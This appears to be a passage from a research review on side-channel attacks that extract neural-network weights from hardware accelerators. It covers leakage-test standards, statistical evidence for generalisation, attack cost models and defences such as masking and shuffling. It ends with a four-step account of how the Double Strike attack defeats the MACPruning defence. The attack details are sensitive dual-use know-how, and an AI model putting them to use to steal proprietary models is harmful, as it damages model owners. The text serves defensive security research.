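ISO/IEC 17825 is a leakage-testing standard for encryption devices, so passing it certifies nothing about a neural-network accelerator. But it does show the limits of standardised leakage testing. According to its introduction, the method does not cover all possible attacks and can provide only low to medium assurance. One reason is that testers treat the device as a closed box and do not account for implementation details, such as unrelated operations that run in parallel. In an accelerator, such details often determine whether an attack works.

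ISO/IEC also states that attackers with more resources may succeed against a device that has passed, and that the pass criteria should depend on the type of device. A simple chip without an operating system, for example, should have different criteria from one with complex software.

The most detailed criticism concerns the first edition, from 2016, which the 2024 edition replaced. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, found that it could fail in both directions:

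- **False alarms:** The 2016 edition accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm at each point in a trace. It required a second test to confirm any leak, but with 600 independent points, the chance that both tests would give a false alarm at the same point was still more than half. At 129,000 points, the length of the FINN traces described earlier, it would be almost certain. The stricter threshold of 4.5 nearly eliminates this problem.
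- **Missed leaks:** On three real devices, the smallest differences that still allowed an attacker to recover part of a key were around 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size at a single point takes about 32,500 traces, if the researcher accepts a 5% risk of each type of error. The 2016 edition required 10,000 traces at the lower of its two security levels and 100,000 at the higher.

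A trace usually leaks at several points, so a test is more likely to catch at least one leak. In an example with about 30 leaking points, Whitnall and Oswald found that 100,000 traces were enough to detect differences of 0.04, while 10,000 fell just short. Detecting a difference of 0.001 at a single point would take about 52 million traces. A pass therefore means that a particular set of tests detected no leak with a particular number of traces.

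### How many designs are enough?

Suppose researchers try an attack on three new designs and it works on all three. If the attack works on a share p of all designs, and the three are a random sample, the probability of three successes is p³. The smallest p that is still plausible at 95% one-sided confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

p³ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37

Three successes in three tests therefore support only the claim that the attack works on at least 37% of designs. The true share may be much higher, but three tests cannot show that. The table gives the corresponding lower limits for other results.

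| Designs tested | Successes | Lower limit on the share of designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 3 | 37% |
| 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 10 | 9 | 61% |
| 29 | 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |

Liu and colleagues recovered image classes from two very different devices. Even if both had been held-out designs from a fair sample, two successes would only support the claim that the attack works on at least 22% of designs.

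Recording more traces does not solve this problem. Let B be the standard deviation of an attack's accuracy between designs, and W the standard deviation of the results for individual traces on one design. With D designs and n traces from each, the standard error of the average accuracy is

√(B²/D + W²/(D·n))

Suppose B is 30 percentage points and W is 40.

| Designs | Traces per design | Standard error |
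|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 35 points |
| 1 | 5 million | 30 points |
| 10 | 5 | 11 points |

Going from five traces to five million on one chip barely helps to test whether an attack is general, because the traces still cover only one design. Fifty traces spread over ten designs are much better evidence of how the attack would do on an eleventh. Researchers cannot even estimate B from a single design.

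These calculations assume that the tested designs are a fair sample of those the claim covers. Researchers tend to choose chips that are cheap, well documented and easy to measure, and an attack probably works better on those. The two closely related Jetson boards in BarraCUDA, for example, are weaker evidence about GPUs in general than two unrelated ones would be. It is better to list the products the claim covers and draw the test designs from that list at random.

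The researchers also have to report every design they tried. If they tried six and published only the three successes, readers would calculate a lower limit of 37% instead of about 15%, the correct figure for three successes out of six.

Testing 59 designs is unrealistic if each one takes weeks of reverse engineering. A narrower claim, such as "this attack works on accelerators that FINN generates with these settings", needs less evidence and is much easier to test than "this attack works on FPGAs".

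### Simulation and measurement

In a simulation, researchers can change one factor while keeping the others fixed. This let Qaiss and colleagues separate the effects of rounding, depth and noise, which would be very difficult on a real GPU. A noise-free simulation also gives an upper limit on an attack's success, because an attack that cannot recover a model from perfect readings is unlikely to do so from noisy readings of the same values.

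However, Qaiss and colleagues deliberately left interference, misaligned traces and differences between individual devices out of their simulation. Brosch and colleagues tested CPA both in a noise-free simulation and on a real FPGA, and it failed with fewer parallel units on the FPGA.

Testing an attack on simulated designs also cannot replace testing it on a sample of real ones. Weerasena and Mishra's success on six simulated accelerators, for example, does not show how many commercial chips follow the rules they assumed.

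The two approaches work best together. Researchers can measure the noise on a real chip, then simulate the attack with that noise to find out which factor limits it. Qaiss and colleagues had to infer BarraCUDA's noise level from its success rate because they found no direct way to determine it from the material its inventors had released. Future papers could make this inference unnecessary by reporting the signal strength and noise at each point they attack.

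### Re-running published attacks

Other researchers should be able to repeat an attack's original result before anyone tests whether it works on other devices. Nayan and colleagues checked whether this was possible for attacks that extract models from phones and other devices. They looked for each project's code and gave two graduate students in cybersecurity up to a week to reproduce the published results.

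Their list includes 14 attacks that observe signals or data moving through the hardware, most of them side-channel attacks. Only three had public code, and the students reproduced two of those. Three others, including CSI NN, used power or electromagnetic measurements, but nobody re-ran them because they had no public code.

Repeating an attack's results does not show that the attack generalises. The students reproduced two attacks, but neither worked on models from real apps. DeepSniffer, which infers a network's architecture from memory traffic, matched its published results but could not infer the layers of the app models because the log files were incompatible. DeepSteal, which recovers information about weights by disturbing a device's memory, could not run the app models because its code supported only four outdated architectures.

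These failures reflect problems with the software more than with the leaks. An incompatible file does not mean the signal is missing, and another team might have fixed the problem in a month. Nayan and colleagues found that projects failed because of missing modules, dead links to models or data, and outdated software, and that projects more than five years old were the hardest to reproduce. Still, if other researchers cannot run an attack on new models, its generality remains untested.

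### Shared datasets and responsible disclosure

To repeat a physical attack, other researchers need the traces or the same equipment as well as public code. Sharing traces is often practical. The 6,400 labelled traces of FINN accelerators contain about 826 million readings, which would take up less than 2 gigabytes at two bytes per reading. Twenty million traces of 10,000 one-byte readings would take up 200 gigabytes, which is inconvenient but feasible.

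A useful dataset would record which unit, setup, network and software version produced each trace, so that others can hold out whole groups of traces for testing. It should also give the order of the recordings, so that others can check whether a classifier has learned a gradual change in temperature instead of the secret.

A public dataset becomes a weaker test as researchers adjust their methods to it. An independent laboratory could keep some designs secret and run submitted attacks on them. Chip vendors could contribute unreleased designs, so that no attacker would have had the chance to practice on them.

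Labelled traces from a commercial chip can also help a thief, because they can replace part of the profiling. Researchers should therefore tell the vendor first and agree on a publication date. Vendors can sometimes use a software update to change how the chip schedules its work, but they cannot replace the circuits in devices they have already sold.

A fair test is compatible with responsible disclosure. For a product on sale, researchers can publish the protocol, assumptions, preparation time and all failures while withholding finished templates and exact probe positions. An independent laboratory can check the withheld material. Researchers can usually publish everything if they use an open-source accelerator and test networks, since neither contains trade secrets.

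## What does an attack cost in total, and can a defender rely on that cost?

Stealing the first model from a new chip design takes the most effort, because the attacker has to work out the design before recovering any weights. Stealing later models from the same design takes less. A defender can rely on the difficulty of working out the design only until one attacker has done it and shared the result. The effort needed to recover each model is a more lasting obstacle, and a defender can increase it without keeping anything about the chip secret.

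### One-off costs and costs per model

The total cost of an attack is

total = R + N(T + A)

where R is the cost of reverse-engineering the design, N is the number of models the attacker steals, T is the cost of collecting traces for one model, and A is the cost of analysing them. The average cost per model is R/N + T + A. Suppose R is $200,000, and T and A together come to $5,000.

| Models stolen | Total cost | Average cost per model |
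|---|---|---|
| 1 | $205,000 | $205,000 |
| 10 | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| 100 | $700,000 | $7,000 |

N is the number of models, not devices. If a manufacturer sells a million cameras that all run the same network, a thief has to recover the network from only one of them.

Some of the reverse engineering may have to be repeated for each model. TensorRT, for example, can use different code to compute a new network's layers, and the work of analysing that code should be added to the total for that model.

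### Five million weights at six minutes each

On the Jetson Nano, BarraCUDA took six minutes to extract each 16-bit weight. At that rate, a network with five million weights, about the size of EfficientNet-B0, would take 500,000 hours, or about 57 years, on one machine. Splitting the work across 1,000 machines would reduce that to about 21 days. Qaiss and colleagues estimated that 2,400 hours of GPU time cost just over $5,000, or about $2 an hour. At that price, 500,000 hours would cost around $1 million.

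For this attack, the estimate is a lower bound:

- It covers only A. The attacker also has to pay for the reverse engineering and for collecting and aligning the traces.
- The six minutes apply to the first two layers, and deeper layers of a trained network need more traces. If the average weight took ten times as long, 1,000 machines would need about seven months.
- The attacker has to recover the layers in order, and also the weights within each kernel. To keep 1,000 machines busy, several may have to work on the same weight. The software by Horvath and colleagues makes this possible, because it can combine statistics from separate batches of traces.
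- The machines need access to the data. A trace of the first convolutional layer had 400,000 readings, so 20 million traces would fill about 8 terabytes at one byte per reading.

Horvath and colleagues judged that extracting a full model was beyond their computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state. But deeper layers may need many more traces, so money alone may not be enough. A better leakage model or faster software could, however, greatly reduce the resources a future attack needs.

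### Training or copying a model instead

A thief could instead train a similar network. According to Horvath and colleagues, training often takes days or weeks on specialised hardware, which is far less than 57 machine-years. Stealing the weights therefore doesn't save computing time in this example, but it spares the thief from collecting the data and hiring experts. Collecting the data may be impossible if the network learned from private medical records.

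Larger models are not necessarily better targets. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training models such as GPT-4. But at six minutes per weight and $2 an hour, recovering 100 billion weights would cost about $20 billion. At the same rates, recovering 100,000 additional weights trained on top of a public model would take 10,000 hours and cost about $20,000, if the chip kept them separate from the public ones.

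A thief can also copy a model by querying the device and training a substitute on its answers. This requires no probe and no knowledge of the chip, so R is close to zero. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) points out that queries normally don't reveal the exact weights, only enough to build a model that behaves similarly. That may be enough for someone who wants to sell a cheap imitation. An online service can limit the number of queries, but the owner of a camera can usually run it as often as they like.

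It is unclear how good such a substitute would be. Coqueret and colleagues trained one that was much less accurate than their side-channel copy, but they trained it on queries designed for the side-channel attack. An attacker who chose realistic images would probably do better. A defender who protects a chip against probes but allows unlimited queries may therefore block only the more expensive attack.

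### How smartcard evaluators score an attack

Smartcard evaluators working under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, have a formal method for rating the cost of an attack. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the rules for the EU's scheme.

The evaluators score two phases separately. Identification is developing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is repeating it on another copy of the product, using instructions from the first phase. The table gives the points from the February 2025 draft, but the version that applies is the final one from December 2025, according to ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), a web page that the agency keeps updated.

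| Factor | Lowest and highest level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour; over four months | 0 to 6 | 0 to 10 |
| Expertise | Layperson; experts in several fields | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public; known to a few individuals | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5, or "not practical" |
| Access | Fewer than 10 samples; more than 100 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment | None; several kinds of custom equipment | 0 to 7 | 0 to 8 |
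| Special test samples | Public; never leave the developer | 0 to 9 | Not scored |

Suppose an expert takes three weeks to develop an attack, using public information, a few cards and specialised equipment. Identification scores 3 + 5 + 3 = 11 points. A less expert attacker then repeats the attack in two days with similar equipment, which scores 4 + 2 + 4 = 10. The total of 21 falls in the second of four bands, "enhanced-basic". If the expert had also needed information that only certain teams at the manufacturer have, identification would score four more points, and the total of 25 would put the card in the "moderate" band. A total of 31 or more is "high".

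Identification corresponds roughly to R and exploitation to T + A, although identification also includes demonstrating the attack once. ENISA wrote the scale for smartcards, so a total score for an accelerator would mean little, but its individual factors still help compare attacks.

Developing the attack is often the hard part for a smartcard, whose key may be only 16 bytes long, but a neural network has millions of weights, so exploitation can also take months. The number of samples and the equipment matter less, because the boards in the BarraCUDA experiments are on general sale and the rules class a workstation for electromagnetic measurements as specialised rather than custom equipment.

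Special test samples are copies of the product on which evaluators can load their own software or set the secret. They serve as profiling devices, and an attacker may be able to use a development board with the same chip instead. ENISA calls this substitute a "sibling product" and tells evaluators to take its availability into account. A manufacturer that locks its cameras gains little protection if the chip vendor sells an open board to the public.

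Two other rules are useful for judging attacks on neural networks. If an experiment reveals only part of a secret, the evaluators must consider how an attacker would get the rest. Recovering nine weights would not count as stealing a model unless the attacker could realistically recover the others. And if every copy of a product contains the same master key, exploitation adds nothing to the score once an attacker has extracted the key. The same applies to a network installed in every copy of a camera.

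ENISA assumes that the first attacker shares complete instructions with everyone else. It calls this the worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share their methods. The assumption is more realistic for academic attacks, because researchers publish them.

### Do AI tools make reverse engineering cheaper?

AI tools could lower R, since much of the work is reading low-level code and writing analysis software. None of the accelerator attacks described so far includes a measurement of this saving, and there is no baseline for comparison without the working hours spent on BarraCUDA.

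The closest measurement is the computing time of the classifier by Lomet and colleagues, but that classifier could not have worked out how an unfamiliar chip operates. Researchers could measure the effect of AI tools on R by giving several teams the same unfamiliar chip, letting only some of them use the tools, and comparing the hours they needed.

A lower R would matter most to an attacker who wants only one model. If AI tools cut R by 90% in the earlier example, a single model would cost $25,000 instead of $205,000. For an attacker who steals 100 models, the average cost per model would fall only from $7,000 to $5,200.

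### Is a secret design a defence?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. One reason is that an army can replace a key much more easily than a whole system. By the same principle, an accelerator's weights should be safe even from an attacker who knows how the chip and its software work.

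Keeping a design secret raises R, but an attacker can often discover the design from the product itself, as the attacks on the Jetson boards and the encrypted DPU showed. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, describe how attackers can work out even the circuit layout by removing a chip's layers and photographing them. This technique has already revealed entire designs.

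Publishing a chip's design removes much of the protection for every chip of that type, including those already sold. The vendor cannot make the design secret again and may be unable to change the circuit. The owner of a stolen model also cannot disable it the way a bank can cancel a stolen key, because the copy keeps working even after the owner trains a new model.

The main argument for secrecy is that delaying an attack is useful. ENISA gives points for secret knowledge, and it considers an attack impractical if it takes too long to be useful. For example, if a bank cancels a lost card's key within days, an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card contains a key that the whole system uses, an attack that takes a year may still be useful.

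In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) apply a similar argument to neural networks. They expect a better model to replace the secret one within a few years or even months, which makes a very slow attack pointless.

However, secrecy delays an attacker only once per chip design. Suppose a company uses the same chip for five years and replaces its model every three months, and an attacker needs six months to work out the design. Secrecy protects the first two models, which the company has replaced by then. The attacker can start on each of the remaining 18 as soon as it appears, and only T and A delay the theft.

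Secrecy therefore works best for products with a short life or models that quickly lose their value. It is a poor defence for a chip that stays in cars or medical devices for ten years.

### Masking

Masking splits each secret value into random parts, called shares. Suppose a chip processes the partial sum 23 and uses 8-bit numbers, which start again at 0 after 255. In one run, it might process 123 and 156, which add up to 279, or 23 after subtracting 256. In the next, it might process 200 and 79. Each share on its own is random, so the number of 1 bits in it is unrelated to 23, and ordinary correlation power analysis (CPA) fails. Knowing how masking works doesn't help the attacker, because the chip draws new random numbers for every run.

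Multiplication by a known input is easy to mask. If 23 is split into the shares 123 and 156, which add up to 23 modulo 256, the chip can double each share separately and the results will add up to 46 modulo 256. ReLU is harder to mask because it depends on whether the whole value is negative, which neither share reveals. The chip needs special circuits to determine the sign without combining the shares.

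Masking makes an attack harder but not impossible. An attacker can combine the signals from both shares, although this usually takes many more traces. A flaw in the circuit can also expose the secret. Puškáč and colleagues report that other researchers broke an improved masked design through a power leak caused by heat.

### Shuffling

Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications in every run but, unlike masking, leaves the secret values in the signal. Without shuffling, the chip uses each weight at the same moment in every run. If a neuron has 100 inputs and the order is random, a particular weight appears at that moment in only 1% of the traces. The correlation then falls to about a hundredth, so CPA needs about 10,000 times as many traces. An attacker who adds up the readings from all 100 moments needs only about 100 times as many as without shuffling.

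The random order must stay secret during the run. Earlier software chose it with the Fisher-Yates algorithm, which repeatedly picks a random position and swaps two entries. The software picks each position by dividing a random number by the number of remaining entries and keeping the remainder. Other researchers found that the power used by this division revealed the position, so an attacker could put the pieces of each trace back in their original order.

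Puškáč and colleagues replaced the vulnerable step with one that masks the position and recovers it without a division. In their tests on an ARM microcontroller, CPA no longer recovered the weights of a small network. The tests are good evidence that the change stops the known attack, but they do not cover every other way the new steps might leak.

Shuffling can also be built into the processor. In *PermuteV*, Narkthong and Xu (2025) modified an open-source processor so that it starts each loop at a random point and shuffles the steps in small blocks. In their tests, blocks of four to eight steps were enough to hide the weights. Manufacturers have to design this circuit into the chip, so it cannot protect devices already in use.

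It's unclear how well shuffling would work on a parallel accelerator. Horvath and colleagues suggest it as a defence for GPUs, whereas Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) argue in *No TPU Left Behind* that existing methods assume sequential processing and are incompatible with GPUs and tensor processing units. A GPU could in principle shuffle groups of multiplications instead of single ones, but users cannot easily change the order in closed software such as TensorRT.

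### Random delays, shielding and noise

Desynchronisation adds random delays, so an operation happens at different times in different traces. Breier and colleagues used it to hide which activation function a microcontroller computes. It raised the average time for ReLU from about 0.02 to 6.31 milliseconds and for sigmoid from about 0.45 to 6.72 milliseconds. Individual times then varied so much that the two functions' timings overlapped.

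However, the gap between the averages barely changed, from 0.43 milliseconds without the defence to 0.41 with it, because both functions received the same average delay. An attacker who can time many runs could probably still tell the functions apart. The defence passed a leakage test run by Breier and colleagues, but that test compared fixed and random inputs to the same function and did not compare different functions.

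Random delays may also fail against neural networks that recognise a pattern wherever it occurs in a trace. *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (Yan, Chang and Zhang, 2023) makes this argument and proposes a circuit that instead disturbs the chip's power use in a pattern calculated to mislead the attacker's classifier. In tests on NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator, the circuit protected the model's architecture against a range of classifiers. CPA on weights does not use a classifier, so the disturbance would probably act as ordinary noise against it.

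Shielding weakens the electromagnetic signal before it reaches a probe. It may help against measurements from a distance, but an owner can open the device and remove the shield. For BarraCUDA, the researchers took the heatsinks off both boards. A shield also does not stop an attacker from measuring power at the supply.

Horvath and colleagues suggest a defense with less overhead, which is to start each running total of products with the kernel's bias instead of zero. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together. With 16-bit numbers, this raises the number of possibilities from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. The defense does not work for the 8-bit networks on the Jetson Orin Nano, because their biases are in a different number format.

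### Several versions of the same network

Most of these defences require changes to the chip or its low-level software, which the buyer of a commercial accelerator usually cannot make. Kurian and colleagues therefore developed one for Google's Edge TPU that changes only the model. They train several versions of each layer with different weights, and any combination gives a working network. On each run, the chip uses one randomly chosen version of each layer. Three layers with two versions each give 2³ = 8 possible networks.

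The Edge TPU can't execute an instruction such as "if the random number is 2, use version 2". Instead, it multiplies the chosen version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results. For convolutional layers, it has to compute every version and then discard the results it doesn't need.

In the strongest configuration, the leakage test result stayed below the usual threshold of 4.5 for most of the network, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The defence therefore weakens the signal, but a test with more traces could still find a leak. If each of V versions is active in one trace out of V, the correlation for a weight falls to about 1/V of its original value, and the attacker needs about V² times as many traces. With three versions, attacking the first layer would take about nine times as many traces. Deeper layers should be harder to attack, because the attacker also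 has to know which versions produced their inputs.

Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not know the chip's internal organisation, compiler or instruction set. A stricter test would involve an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works and tries to recognise the active version in each trace. An attacker who succeeded could sort the traces by version and remove much of the protection. They would need only one version of each layer, since any combination of versions works.

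### What the defences cost the defender

The table shows the overheads that researchers have reported.

| Defence | Hardware | Reported overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking of part of a network | Custom circuit | Twice the running time, 2.7 times as many logic elements | Puškáč and colleagues |
| Masking of a whole network | FPGA | 3.5% more running time, 5.9 times the circuit area | Narkthong and Xu |
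| Masking with a different circuit technique | Custom circuit | 64% more area, 5.5 times the energy | Breier and colleagues |
| Shuffling of instructions | Modified processor | 13.7% to 41.8% more running time, 22.7% more area | Narkthong and Xu |
| Shuffling of loop steps | Modified processor | Negligible running time, little extra area | Narkthong and Xu |
| Protected choice of the random order | Microcontroller | 0.49% to 4% more time than unprotected shuffling | Puškáč and colleagues |
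| Random delays in activation functions | Microcontroller | 2.8% to 11% more time in a large layer | Breier and colleagues |
| Several versions of each layer | Edge TPU | Model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions | Kurian and colleagues |

Puškáč and colleagues say the masked version of a whole network takes 3.5 times as long to run. This is probably a mistake, because both Narkthong and Xu and Breier and colleagues say it takes 3.5% longer.

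The low percentages are for different kinds of protection. Random delays, for example, add 2.8% to 11% but hide only the timing of activation functions, leaving the weights exposed to CPA. Masking protects the weights more thoroughly, but a chip with 5.9 times the circuit area would be too expensive for many cameras and sensors. The defender also incurs the overhead on every device, while the attacker has to collect the extra traces only once per model.

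### How Double Strike broke a cheaper defence

Researchers have tried to avoid these overheads with approximate computing, which saves work by accepting slightly less accurate results. MACPruning, a defence by Ding and colleagues, randomly skips some pixels in a network's first layer but always processes those that matter most for accuracy. Because the skips are random, an attacker can't predict the timing of the remaining operations or the values of the partial sums. Ding and colleagues calculated that the number of traces needed for an attack would grow exponentially.

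In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) found a way around the defence. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed that the attacker knows the defence's code but not its random choices or which pixels are important. The code first checks whether a pixel is important and, if not, whether to skip it. On a microcontroller, the three possible outcomes take different paths through the code, so they leave patterns of different lengths and shapes in the trace.

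The attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker works out which pattern belongs to which outcome.
2. Software finds these patterns in each trace and labels every operation.
3. The attacker sets the skipped pixels to zero in a copy of each input, so that the predicted partial sums are correct again.
4. The attacker cuts out the operations on important pixels and joins them together. The same weight then appears at the same time in every trace, and ordinary CPA works.

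Casalino and colleagues tested the attack on an ARM microcontroller. The first layer of their network had five neurons, and they targeted seven weights in each, for a total of 35. Of these, 25 were important and ten were not.

| Defence and attack | Important weights recovered with up to 50,000 traces |
|---|---|
| MACPruning on, ordinary CPA | 3 of 25 |
| MACPruning on, new attack | 24 of 25 |

Without the defence, ordinary CPA recovered 34 of the 35 weights. The new attack also recovered all ten of the less important weights, although it was not designed to. On this chip, a weight continued to affect the signal during the next operation, so when an important pixel followed a less important one, the attacker's shortened trace contained information about both.

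Rewriting the code without branches would probably not solve the problem. Casalino and colleagues explain that processing a pixel and skipping it would still leave different patterns, so over many runs an attacker would notice that the chip never skips the important pixels. They describe how to adapt the attack to branch-free code, and they attribute the weakness to the decision to treat important pixels differently.

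Casalino and colleagues tested only a small network on a simple processor, and they gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights. They also had to build their own version of MACPruning from the published description, because Ding and colleagues had not released their code. The result is strong evidence against MACPruning on microcontrollers, but it does not show that every defence based on approximate computing would fail. Casalino and colleagues released their code and traces, so other researchers can test a repaired version against the same attack.
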